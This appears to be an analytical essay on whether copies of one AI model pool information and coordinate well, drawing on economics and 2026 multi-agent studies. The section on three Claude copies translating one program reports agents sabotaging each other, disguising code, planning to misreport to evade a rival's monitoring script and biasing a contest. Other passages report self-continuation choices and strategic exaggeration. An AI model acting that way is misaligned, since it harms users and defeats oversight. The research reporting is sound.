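In recursive delegation, a model answers a question by consulting copies of itself, which can consult further copies. To answer a question about 1,000 documents, a model could give ten copies 100 documents each, and each of those could give ten more copies ten documents each. The first model then reads only ten answers. If a detail in one document matters only in combination with a detail in another, it may be left out of those answers, because a copy that reads only one of the documents has no way to tell that the detail is important.

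### Why copies might have nothing to fight over

The argument that copies would cooperate is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, programs that would reproduce the working of a particular human brain. Every copy of a saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties. The emulation's owner could test some copies thoroughly and then run any number of others from the same saved state.

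Shulman expected competition to favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Such a group could store a worker's state when it was most productive, start a fresh copy from it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Workers who cared about their own survival would resist this. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage cooperation. If it expected to become two copies and cared equally about both, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

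In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) extended the argument to AI in general. Designers might build minds without self-interest, and identical minds with the same goals could then cooperate without enforcement. Sotala also expected copies to understand one another better because they would attach the same concepts to the same words, avoiding a common cause of misunderstanding between people.

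Patel concludes that a company run by copies of one AI would have "no principal-agent problem", which is the difficulty of relying on someone who knows more than you do and may want something different. The copies could also exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate miscommunication.

These arguments concern what designers could build. Sotala notes that perfect cooperation and better communication depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects the conflict of interest between a firm and its shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

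### Shared values and poor coordination

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, the best one-bit scheme for the truck has the two depots use different cut-offs. Two copies that start from the same prompt and reason in the same way will choose the same cut-off, which lowers the average yield from 64.8 to at most 62.5. To do better, they need something to distinguish them, such as an instruction that one is "north" and the other is "south".

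In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents began building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a larger version, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes, so only a small fraction of their work entered the final program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference. All the agents in a swarm had the same goal, so conflicting aims probably don't explain the wasted work.

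Hanson also doubted that shared values would be easy to maintain. A large mind's values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned, so copies that adapt to different work may develop different values. Shulman's remedy was to delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one. Hanson objected that this would slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what specialised copies have learned into one mind. The remedy also makes local information harder to keep, because a copy that restarts from a saved state every morning loses whatever it learned about the depot the day before and has to spend time or computation learning it again.

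Hanson argued that many of the gains Shulman described do not require shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade already allow self-interested people to coordinate, and an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. In an addendum, he conceded that copies trained for the same work would share values more easily and so coordinate "a bit better", but he saw no reason to expect this to extend to much larger groups. Hanson and Shulman agree that copying helps, but disagree about how much it helps and what must be given up to keep copies alike.

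### Who can own local knowledge?

The information half of the problem does not depend on loyalty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party puts effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the income according to what each adds to the groups it could work in. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can fall back on running it alone, so she gains more from her effort.

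The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could obtain without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6. If she owns her own café, it is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive when

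λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, the condition requires joint direction to make effort more than 60% more productive.

In the model so far, headquarters can run a café without the manager's knowledge. If only she can hold that knowledge, as Hayek believed, a café is useless to headquarters without her. Central ownership then removes her fallback without improving headquarters' incentives, so the managers should own the cafés however large λ is. If AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the condition above applies again.

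Headquarters must also be able to process what it owns. With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K cafés at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can read much more at once than a human manager and can search even larger collections of data for relevant facts.

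They point to early signs of this shift. In the 1980s, a headquarters computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its head office, where category managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that software can move decisions to the centre, but not whether it did so for the reasons in the model.

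Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also explain why some decisions would stay local even if machines made all of them. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to act on its own. No set of instructions covers every situation, so a distant agent may need authority to deal with surprises. Rare events leave little data to learn from, and the law may require a human on site. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to account for a shrinking share of the economy.

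In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain skill in marketing and supply is already at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual. A restaurant owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock may no longer need a headquarters. Goldfarb adds that online marketplaces already coordinate many independent sellers without making their business decisions, and that powerful AI may spread as widely as personal computers did. His argument depends on wide access to AI, which competition and regulation will affect.

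Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also move from the centre to local decision-makers, but argue that the centre keeps its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. For the depots, that would be the case if matching the two departure times mattered more than getting each one right. Neither side has measured how often decisions depend on one another enough to give the centre the advantage.

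The model does not deal with misreporting. In it, headquarters either has local knowledge or lacks it, and nobody can supply false information. That is reasonable for till receipts and sensor readings. But if the system learns from notes that managers write, a manager who wants the truck has a reason to slant her notes.

### What copies still have to learn

AI can greatly reduce the cost of reading local records. Suppose it costs 0.5 for a copy to read a depot's orders, compared with 5 for a manager's time. Once the north depot's figure is known, the south depot's orders are worth reading on 80% of mornings instead of 37%. The average yield after costs rises from 58.8 to 65.7, close to the 66.7 that would be possible if information were free.

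Copies of one AI still face the communication limit when they divide 30 items that are useful only in combination, because Nisan and Segal's lower bound on communication holds even for honest agents. Copies can save messages only where their shared training lets them predict what each depot needs, and they still have to communicate the needs they can't predict.

### From the same weights to the same aims

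If the copies at the two depots both try to maximise the firm's total profit, they form a team, and the firm loses only the cost of reading and reporting. If the firm instead scores each copy on its own depot's profit, and the copies pursue their scores, both report 100 and the truck yields 50 again, even though the copies' weights are unchanged.

However, a copy might reason that its counterpart will follow the same rule it does. If both are honest, each depot gains 33.3 on average from the truck, and if both claim 100, each gains 25. Copies that choose a rule before reading the orders should therefore choose honesty. The argument weakens once a copy has read them. If the truck is worth 30 to its depot, the depot gains 9 on average when both copies are honest and 15 when both claim 100. A copy would prefer that both claim 100 whenever the truck is worth less than 50 to its depot.

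*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason in this way. It used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. When it described the players as 100% similar, six models always cooperated, while GPT 5.4 mini still defected every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, chose more or less at random throughout.

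The six cooperative models mostly justified their choice as the best way to increase their own payoff, so their cooperation depends on believing that the other player will match them. Some cooperated even when the similarity score was random noise. Kundu and colleagues prove that if exact copies reason this way, they will play whichever shared strategy is best for all. But they count agents as exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, which they say is rare in practice. The depot copies don't meet this definition if their instructions name different depots.

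For agents that are merely similar, the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If each of n agents believes that any other will copy its change of strategy with probability b, the most that each can lose relative to the best shared strategy is a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of its payoff range. When b is 95%, this maximum loss is 5% for two agents, 37% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The actual loss may be smaller, but the limit offers little reassurance to a designer who plans to run a hundred nearly identical copies. In an earlier test, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) told models that they were playing a shared-fund game against themselves. Whether this made the models contribute more or less depended on the wording of the prompt.

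Copies can also have different aims because a goal can refer to the copy that holds it. Two copies that both have the goal "keep me running" are in conflict whenever there is room for only one. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five openly available models whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the same self, and fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way but stated no preference or intention.

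| What the model learned to call "I" | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts replacement by it |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1% | 47% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% |
| This running instance | 0% | 11% |

A few statements about identity can therefore affect whether copies treat one another as rivals. However, the models only chose between options in imagined situations, and nobody observed how they would act. A broad sense of self also has a drawback, because copies that are loyal to one another may be less loyal to the people they work for. In 43% to 48% of answers, versions that identified with their goal, their preferences or their family of models chose to train a more capable successor as their own continuation. Untrained models did so in only 4% of answers and nearly always had the successor follow its human operator.

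Copies with different contexts can reach different judgments even if they start with the same goal and nobody scores them separately. A copy that has spent a week on the north depot's complaints has seen many reasons to send the truck north and few to send it south, so it may honestly overestimate that depot's needs. The dispatcher then gets a wrong figure even though there is no conflict of interest, and changing the copy's reward will not correct it.

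### Three copies and one program

The simplest way to put copies at odds is to give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic did this in an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three instances of the same Claude model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The instances started with no information about one another. Each episode had a four-hour limit, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

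All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised their code as someone else's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to misreport its program's language to a rival with the same weights, making the Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

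The outcomes depended heavily on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their orders to one another, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

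In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust was likely to win. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their own users had asked for. The contest was a mechanism in the economist's sense, and one participant had biased its rules in its own favour. The copies reached a truce, but it did not give all the users what they wanted, which was impossible from the start.

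The experiment shows that agents with the same weights can still come into conflict when their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic did not report a comparison with mixed groups of models, so the results do not show whether being copies made the agents more or less hostile. The agents' initial ignorance of one another also contributed, since many conflicts ended once they understood each other's orders.

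### Should designers treat copies like employees?

Rauba and colleagues argue that designers should treat a system of AI agents as a principal-agent problem whenever the agents hold private information and may have conflicting goals. They expect agents to hold private information in almost every such system. A worker's context contains material that the orchestrator has not read, and the worker may not pass on its reasoning. Even an orchestrator with the same weights as the worker cannot directly inspect the worker's intentions, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights.

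The orchestrator could ask the workers for all their material, but its own context is limited and models tend to lose track of details in long texts. An orchestrator that read everything would also have little reason to delegate. Better technology might let it monitor workers with less effort, but Rauba and colleagues reply that if monitoring took no effort, there would be no need to delegate. That claim is too strong, since an orchestrator might still delegate to get the work done faster.

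Rauba and colleagues' case for conflicting goals is weaker when the agents are copies. It relies on experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, and they acknowledge that most such research has a human in charge. How often AI agents misreport to one another is a separate empirical question. Copying may even help with a classic problem, that an employer cannot tell what kind of worker she is hiring. An orchestrator that delegates to a copy knows that the copy has the same training, but it cannot see what the copy does after receiving different instructions.

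Rauba and colleagues also write that unequal information is harmless if reports are truthful and everyone's incentives agree. But it can still hurt a team that meets both conditions. A designer who treats every failure as a conflict of interest may add inspections and penalties when the agents only needed a better plan or longer messages.

In the table, "shared goal" means that every copy tries to improve the result for the whole group.

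| Design | Cost of learning local facts | Difficulty of passing them on | Reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | Reduces it, because workers can read cheaply and in parallel | Leaves it, because the orchestrator cannot read everything the workers have read | Removes it with a shared goal; leaves it if each worker pursues its own score |
| Swarm of peers | Reduces it, but copies may duplicate one another's work | Reduces it through a shared forum, though agents still have to choose what to post and read | Removes it with a shared goal; leaves it if instructions conflict |
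| Firm staffed by copies | Reduces it further if the firm can merge what its copies learn | Reduces it greatly if copies can exchange internal representations, which is still speculative | Removes it inside the firm with a shared goal; leaves it between the copies and the owners |
| Recursive delegation | Reduces it, because many copies can each read a small part | Leaves it, because every level shortens what it passes up | Removes it with a shared goal; short lives also give aims less time to diverge |

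## How well do AI teams pool information when their aims agree?

If every copy in a team works for the same result, none gains by misreporting, but they still have to find, share and combine the relevant facts. Researchers measure how well AI agents do this by giving a team one goal, splitting the necessary facts among its members and comparing its answers with those of a single agent that has all the facts. The team does much worse in most of these tests.

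### Two gaps in TeamGym

In October 2026, Park and colleagues published TeamGym, a test environment with problems drawn from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, regulations, company filings, medical records and program code. For each problem, they looked for a set of facts that together settle the answer but leave it open if any one is missing. Suppose a dispatcher wants to know whether a truck can cross a bridge. The truck weighs 9 tons, its load weighs 4 tons and the bridge can carry 12. Together these facts show that the truck cannot cross, but no two of them are enough.

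In the first condition, one agent receives all the decisive facts. In the second, each member of a team receives one of them, and an orchestrator questions the members one at a time and then decides. In the third, the members have to find the same facts in long documents. All the agents in a test are copies of the same model with different contexts.

Averaged over eight models, the success rate falls by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second. Park and colleagues call this the communication gap. It corresponds to the difficulty of passing on and combining facts, which team theory predicts even for honest agents. The rate falls by a further 19.9 points from the second condition to the third. This is the retrieval gap, which corresponds to the effort needed to acquire information. For example, a copy with a long contract in its context may not have noticed the clause that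 matters.

Some of the loss comes simply from formatting errors. About a tenth of the legal team runs ended without a decision because an agent's reply did not follow the required format. Two Claude models produced 250 of these 276 failures. Formatting explains little of the overall result, though, because Park and colleagues still find gaps of 20.5 and 19.9 points when they count only the legal runs that reached a usable decision.

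GPT-5.5 was the strongest model tested. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3. GPT-5.5's communication gap depended heavily on the subject. On one set of company filings, it succeeded 86.7% of the time whether one agent had all the facts or they were divided among a team. Dividing the facts lowered its success from 84.4% to 43.8% on questions about a body of program code, and from 72.2% to 19.4% on 12 code repairs. The comparison may slightly overstate its losses, because Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts.

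### Where the facts go missing

Very short messages are one cause of failure. In two of the legal collections, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time when each message was limited to 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 78.6% when the limit was 128. Doubling the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

The orchestrator's questions can also be too narrow. Park and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 59 finance problems, comparing questioning by an orchestrator with a round in which every member speaks in turn. Speaking in turn scored 17.8 points higher when each member had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one member had all the facts but one. An orchestrator that does not know which facts a member has may ask about one and never hear the others. When they replaced the specific questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the orchestrator's extra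 disadvantage in the second case disappeared.

Agents can also harm a team by speaking when they have nothing useful to say. In a set of tax problems, some members had all the decisive facts and others had none. When the members with none were given long documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Park and colleagues then deleted those members' messages, left everything else unchanged and had the model decide again. The success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%.

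In team theory, an extra message cannot lower the best result a team can reach, because the recipient can ignore it, but the agents in this experiment did not. Asking every copy to report everything it has read can make the decision worse, though the experiment does not show whether the messages misled the decision-maker or made the useful facts harder to find.

An agent that reads other agents' messages before it speaks sometimes correctly combines facts from two of those agents and sometimes repeats a mistake. In tests with the Qwen3 models, adding correct combinations to the record of a conversation raised success by 6 to 18 points, and removing repeated mistakes raised it by 1 to 8 points.

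### Two copies with half a map each

Simple puzzles make it easier to separate poor teamwork from poor problem-solving. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same small maze. Each copy's map was missing about half of the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The copies could write whatever they liked but had to agree on every move.

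The test covered 32 models, the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. About half solved nearly all the mazes when working alone with a complete map. Almost every model did reliably worse when working with a copy of itself than when working alone, and small models trained to imitate larger ones often had the largest drops in performance.

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy put the row first in its coordinates and the other put the column first. The difference was not obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order. The copies chose different conventions despite having the same weights, whereas Sotala expected identical minds to avoid such misunderstandings.

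Sun and colleagues extended this method in August 2026 to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, two copies of a model working together scored 28% lower than one copy working alone. For the weakest models, the drop was about half. GPT-5 scored 0.99 out of 1 alone and 0.93 when paired with a copy of itself.

In another condition, a single agent received both partial views and had to merge them alone. The table gives the average scores of all 11 models.

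| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Networks and family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Scheduling and logic | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent loses little performance when it has to merge the two views itself. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appears only when two copies of the agent have to work together to merge them, so most of the failures do not come from an inability to reason about the combined facts.

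Sun and colleagues trace the failures to four stages of the conversation. A failure at the first stage occurs when an agent makes a claim that nobody's information supports. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its street map and reported walls where there were none. Its partner did not object, and the two planned their route around the imaginary walls. This misreporting wasn't strategic, because the copy gained nothing by it.

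At the second stage, the agents fail to ask for what they need. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, but neither asked the other for a missing clue. They got one of 12 details right. At the third stage, the agents fail to combine their information. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze, then stopped without combining their maps.

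The last stage is checking. In another DeepSeek pair, one copy drew a combined map with a wall on one square and proposed a route through that square. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to point out the contradiction.

Two thirds of the failed attempts involved at least two of these faults, and 13% involved none. An AI judge identified the faults, and its labels agreed reasonably well with four human experts' labels on a sample of 100 conversations. Instructions aimed at all four stages recovered roughly 38% of the loss, which suggests that the faults contribute to it. Pairs of different models failed in the same ways, so shared weights are probably not the main cause.

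Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were exceptions on the scheduling and logic puzzles, where they did better than one copy alone, perhaps because the second copy caught mistakes. All these results come from pairs working on artificial puzzles, and Sun and colleagues have not tested larger groups.

### From two agents to a hundred

*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 copies of the same model on 30 computing tasks. Each agent held part of the data, and every agent had to end up with the correct answer. The paper tested three openly available models from 2025. Their average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

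With GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent's, depending on the type of task. On the harder types, the success rates of teams of 50 were 80% to 100% lower.

Teams do much worse when the agents have to tell one another more. To find the largest number in a divided list, each agent needs to send only the largest number in its own part. On tasks of this kind, teams of 100 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents still succeeded more than 40% of the time. To sort the whole list, the agents may need to exchange almost everything they hold, and no team of 50 or more succeeded on tasks of that kind. Similarly, allocating a single truck requires much less communication than dividing 30 items that are useful only in combination.

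The agents also communicated less per possible pair as the team grew. This may be sensible when a short summary is enough, but it is a serious problem when every agent needs data from every other agent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents often collect enough information but cannot combine it. Their main evidence is that answers were often nearly right. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88% of the available partial credit but succeeded only 62% of the time. But partial credit measures the quality of the answers, so it does not directly show what information each agent had received. Larger teams also faced larger problems, because each additional agent brought more data.

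### Facts that only one agent knows

A group may agree on the wrong answer before its most useful facts come up. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job applicants, Anna and Ben. All four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each knows one point in favour of Ben that the others don't. If all the points are equally important, the group has four reasons to hire Ben and three to hire Anna, but each agent sees only one reason to hire Ben and three to hire Anna.

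Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have used such problems to study human groups since the 1980s. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a version for AI agents, with 400 trials for each of several Claude models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as job applicants or properties, and then voted.

In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of trials, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents could weigh the evidence once they had it. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because the facts every member knew pointed to the wrong option.

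The test is deliberately hard in this respect. A group that settles early loses nothing when the facts everyone knows point to the right option, so these figures do not measure how often AI groups fail in general. They do show that capable, well-intentioned agents can overlook the information their group was set up to combine. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness. Mythos 5's high score suggests that results from older models may not hold for newer ones.

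### When a team does as well or better

Teams do best when their members can work mostly on their own. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a swarm of 45 agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, and independent agents running the same model found 21 with 6.5 million. Per token, the swarm found about three times as many.

However, the swarm searched more of each project than the independent agents, which Anthropic had told to look only in the core parts. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside those parts. Counting only flaws in the core parts, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so together they found far more flaws than either did alone.

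The search also required little pooling of information. One agent could miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. The swarm's freedom to choose where to look helped, but the result does not show that its members could have solved a problem that required combining all their facts.

TeamGym measures its two gaps from an agent that has only the decisive facts, and such an agent is rarely available in practice. A firm with a pile of documents has to choose between one agent that reads them all and a team that divides them. TeamGym also offers a comparison closer to that choice. The table shows how GPT-5.5 did in three collections for which Park and colleagues report results for both the single agent and the team.

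| Documents | Average team size | One agent, decisive facts only | One agent, all documents | Team, decisive facts only | Team, documents divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 2.0 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Annual reports | 3.3 | 100% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Banking regulations | 6.3 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 55.6% |

With annual reports, the team that divided the documents solved 27 of 30 problems and the single agent solved 22. This may be partly because the single agent produced no usable answer in 18 of its 60 attempts across the two finance collections. With contracts, the scores differed by one problem. With banking regulations, the single agent solved 16 of 18 problems and the team solved 10, perhaps because the answer depended on facts from about six members instead of two or three. The samples are small, but they suggest that dividing the reading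 can be worthwhile when few facts have to be combined.

A single agent may also become good enough to leave a team little to add. If one agent already solves 95% of the problems, a team can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points, and the team still has losses from communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues examined when teams beat a single agent in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a study of 260 configurations published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

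### A hundred copies and two opinions

A firm could give 100 copies of an AI the same facts and average their answers, instead of splitting the facts among them. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so this works well if the copies make different mistakes but badly if they tend to make the same ones.

Suppose each copy's estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

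σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of n estimates with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of 100 copies therefore reduces variance about as much as averaging those of two independent judges (100/50.5 ≈ 2).

If each copy's estimate of a truck's value has a standard error of 20, the average of 100 independent estimates has a standard error of 2. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 14.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the average of estimates with correlation ρ can never be more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent estimates, which is two in this case.

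| Correlation between errors | Independent judges that 10 copies are worth | Independent judges that 100 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.5 is an illustration, because Anthropic did not measure the correlation between its models' errors. Besides the 18 agents that picked the same name for a code branch, it found many other cases of copies making the same choice. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

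Agents that make identical choices can also overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all run the same model. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

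Shared errors also weaken checking. Suppose two copies of a model each get 10% of answers wrong, and one checks the other's work. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, so the checker fails in more than half of the cases where the first copy is wrong. A different model, or a copy working from different evidence, may be a better checker even if it is no more accurate on its own.

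The same correlation can be harmless, or even helpful, when the firm wants to compare two things. If the copies at both depots overestimate the truck's value by 15, the dispatcher still sends it to the right one. If each estimate has a standard error of 20, the standard error of their difference is 28.3 when the copies err independently, but 20 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation therefore helps the dispatcher choose between the depots, but doesn't help in judging whether the truck is worth buying.

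## Do AI agents misreport to one another and to those who assign them work?

If the copy at the north depot sends the dispatcher a wrong figure, it may have misread the orders, or it may have read them correctly and then left something out or raised the figure to get the truck. The dispatcher gets bad information in every case, but the false report is strategic only if it serves the copy's payoff. Studies of dishonest AI agents often mix error, withholding and strategic distortion, although the three have different causes.

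One way to tell whether an agent is lying strategically is to change what it stands to gain. A strategic liar should lie more when it gains more from lying, and stop when it gains nothing. Another way is to check what the agent knew when it reported.

### Auctions in which lying does not pay

A false bid that can only hurt the bidder is probably a mistake. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran auctions in which three AI bidders each had a private value between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, as in the truck auction, so no bidder could do better than by bidding its true value.

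All four models in the main test bid too low on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku underbid by $0.50, Gemini 2.0 Flash by $1.60, GPT-4o by $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B by $5.30. Bidding low gains the bidder nothing, though the loss may be small. A bidder who values the item at $40 and bids $5.30 too low against honest rivals gives up about 44 cents of an expected profit of $8.86.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the sealed bids with a price that rose 50 cents at a time, and asked each bidder only whether it wanted to stay in. The winner still paid the price at which its last rival left. At a price of $20, a bidder that values the item at $40 can see that staying is safe, because it can leave later. The average error fell to between 10 and 50 cents for three of the models and to $1.20 for Gemini. Bidders learned nothing new about their own values from the rising price, so it must have helped by making the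 best choice easier to recognise.

In a second task, students ranked schools and could never gain by giving a false ranking. Briefly explaining why honesty was safe cut the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts asking the models to plan ahead or consider their opponents' beliefs made their choices worse overall. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made errors, and report that more capable ones already come close to the truth.

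Models that face identical rules can differ greatly in how truthfully they bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two openly available models in an auction where bidding one's true value was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, although the right bidder won every time. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because the software that read its replies took the first number as the bid instead of the last.

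### Truth plus a constant

With cheap talk, an agent can gain by misleading a listener who believes it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the position of the depot manager who wants the lorry to wait slightly longer than is best for the firm. Each model received the true value (a number between 0 and 1), its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message.

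The theory predicts that a biased adviser will be vague, reporting only a range that contains the true value. In this game it can distinguish at most seven ranges when its bias is 0.01 and at most two when its bias is 0.12. The models instead gave exact numbers, usually the true value plus their bias. If the best delay was 0.4 hours and the bias was 0.12, they would typically report 0.52. With no bias, they reported the true value.

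The size of the exaggeration therefore followed the payoff closely, but the exaggeration was easy to undo because a dispatcher who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the best delay. A fully strategic adviser would expect this correction and allow for it. Some reports may not have been meant as false claims, since most messages were bare numbers, and "0.52" could also be a request.

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of to be honest, barely changed their messages. The newer reasoning models could be strategically vague when prompted. When the prompt gave the number of ranges the theory predicts, they named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models almost never did.

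Both sides do better when the AI adviser exaggerates by a fixed amount than when both act strategically. If the adviser's bias is 0.12 and the dispatcher subtracts it, the dispatcher makes no error and the adviser's loss is 0.014. In the best outcome the theory allows for strategic players, the dispatcher would lose 0.035 and the adviser 0.050. The gain depends on the dispatcher knowing the bias, and on the adviser not learning to add 0.24 once it finds that the dispatcher subtracts 0.12.

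### Ten copies that could share for free

Telling copies of a model to work for the group does not guarantee that they will share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of one model. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Copies could request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and a sender kept whatever it sent.

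The instruction was to maximise the whole group's revenue. However, only the copy that completed a task earned revenue from it, so sending a piece did not change the sender's own total. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, sending everything others asked for and handing in finished tasks immediately.

The eight models, all from 2025, fell short of this to very different degrees. A low score could mean that the copies would not share or that they did not ask for the right things, so Yadav and colleagues let software take over one side of the exchange. When the software requested every missing piece, a low score pointed to copies that did not send what they held. A low score when it instead answered every request truthfully pointed to copies that asked for too little or did not hand in their work. The table gives each score as a share of the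 simple program's result.

| Model | Copies do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
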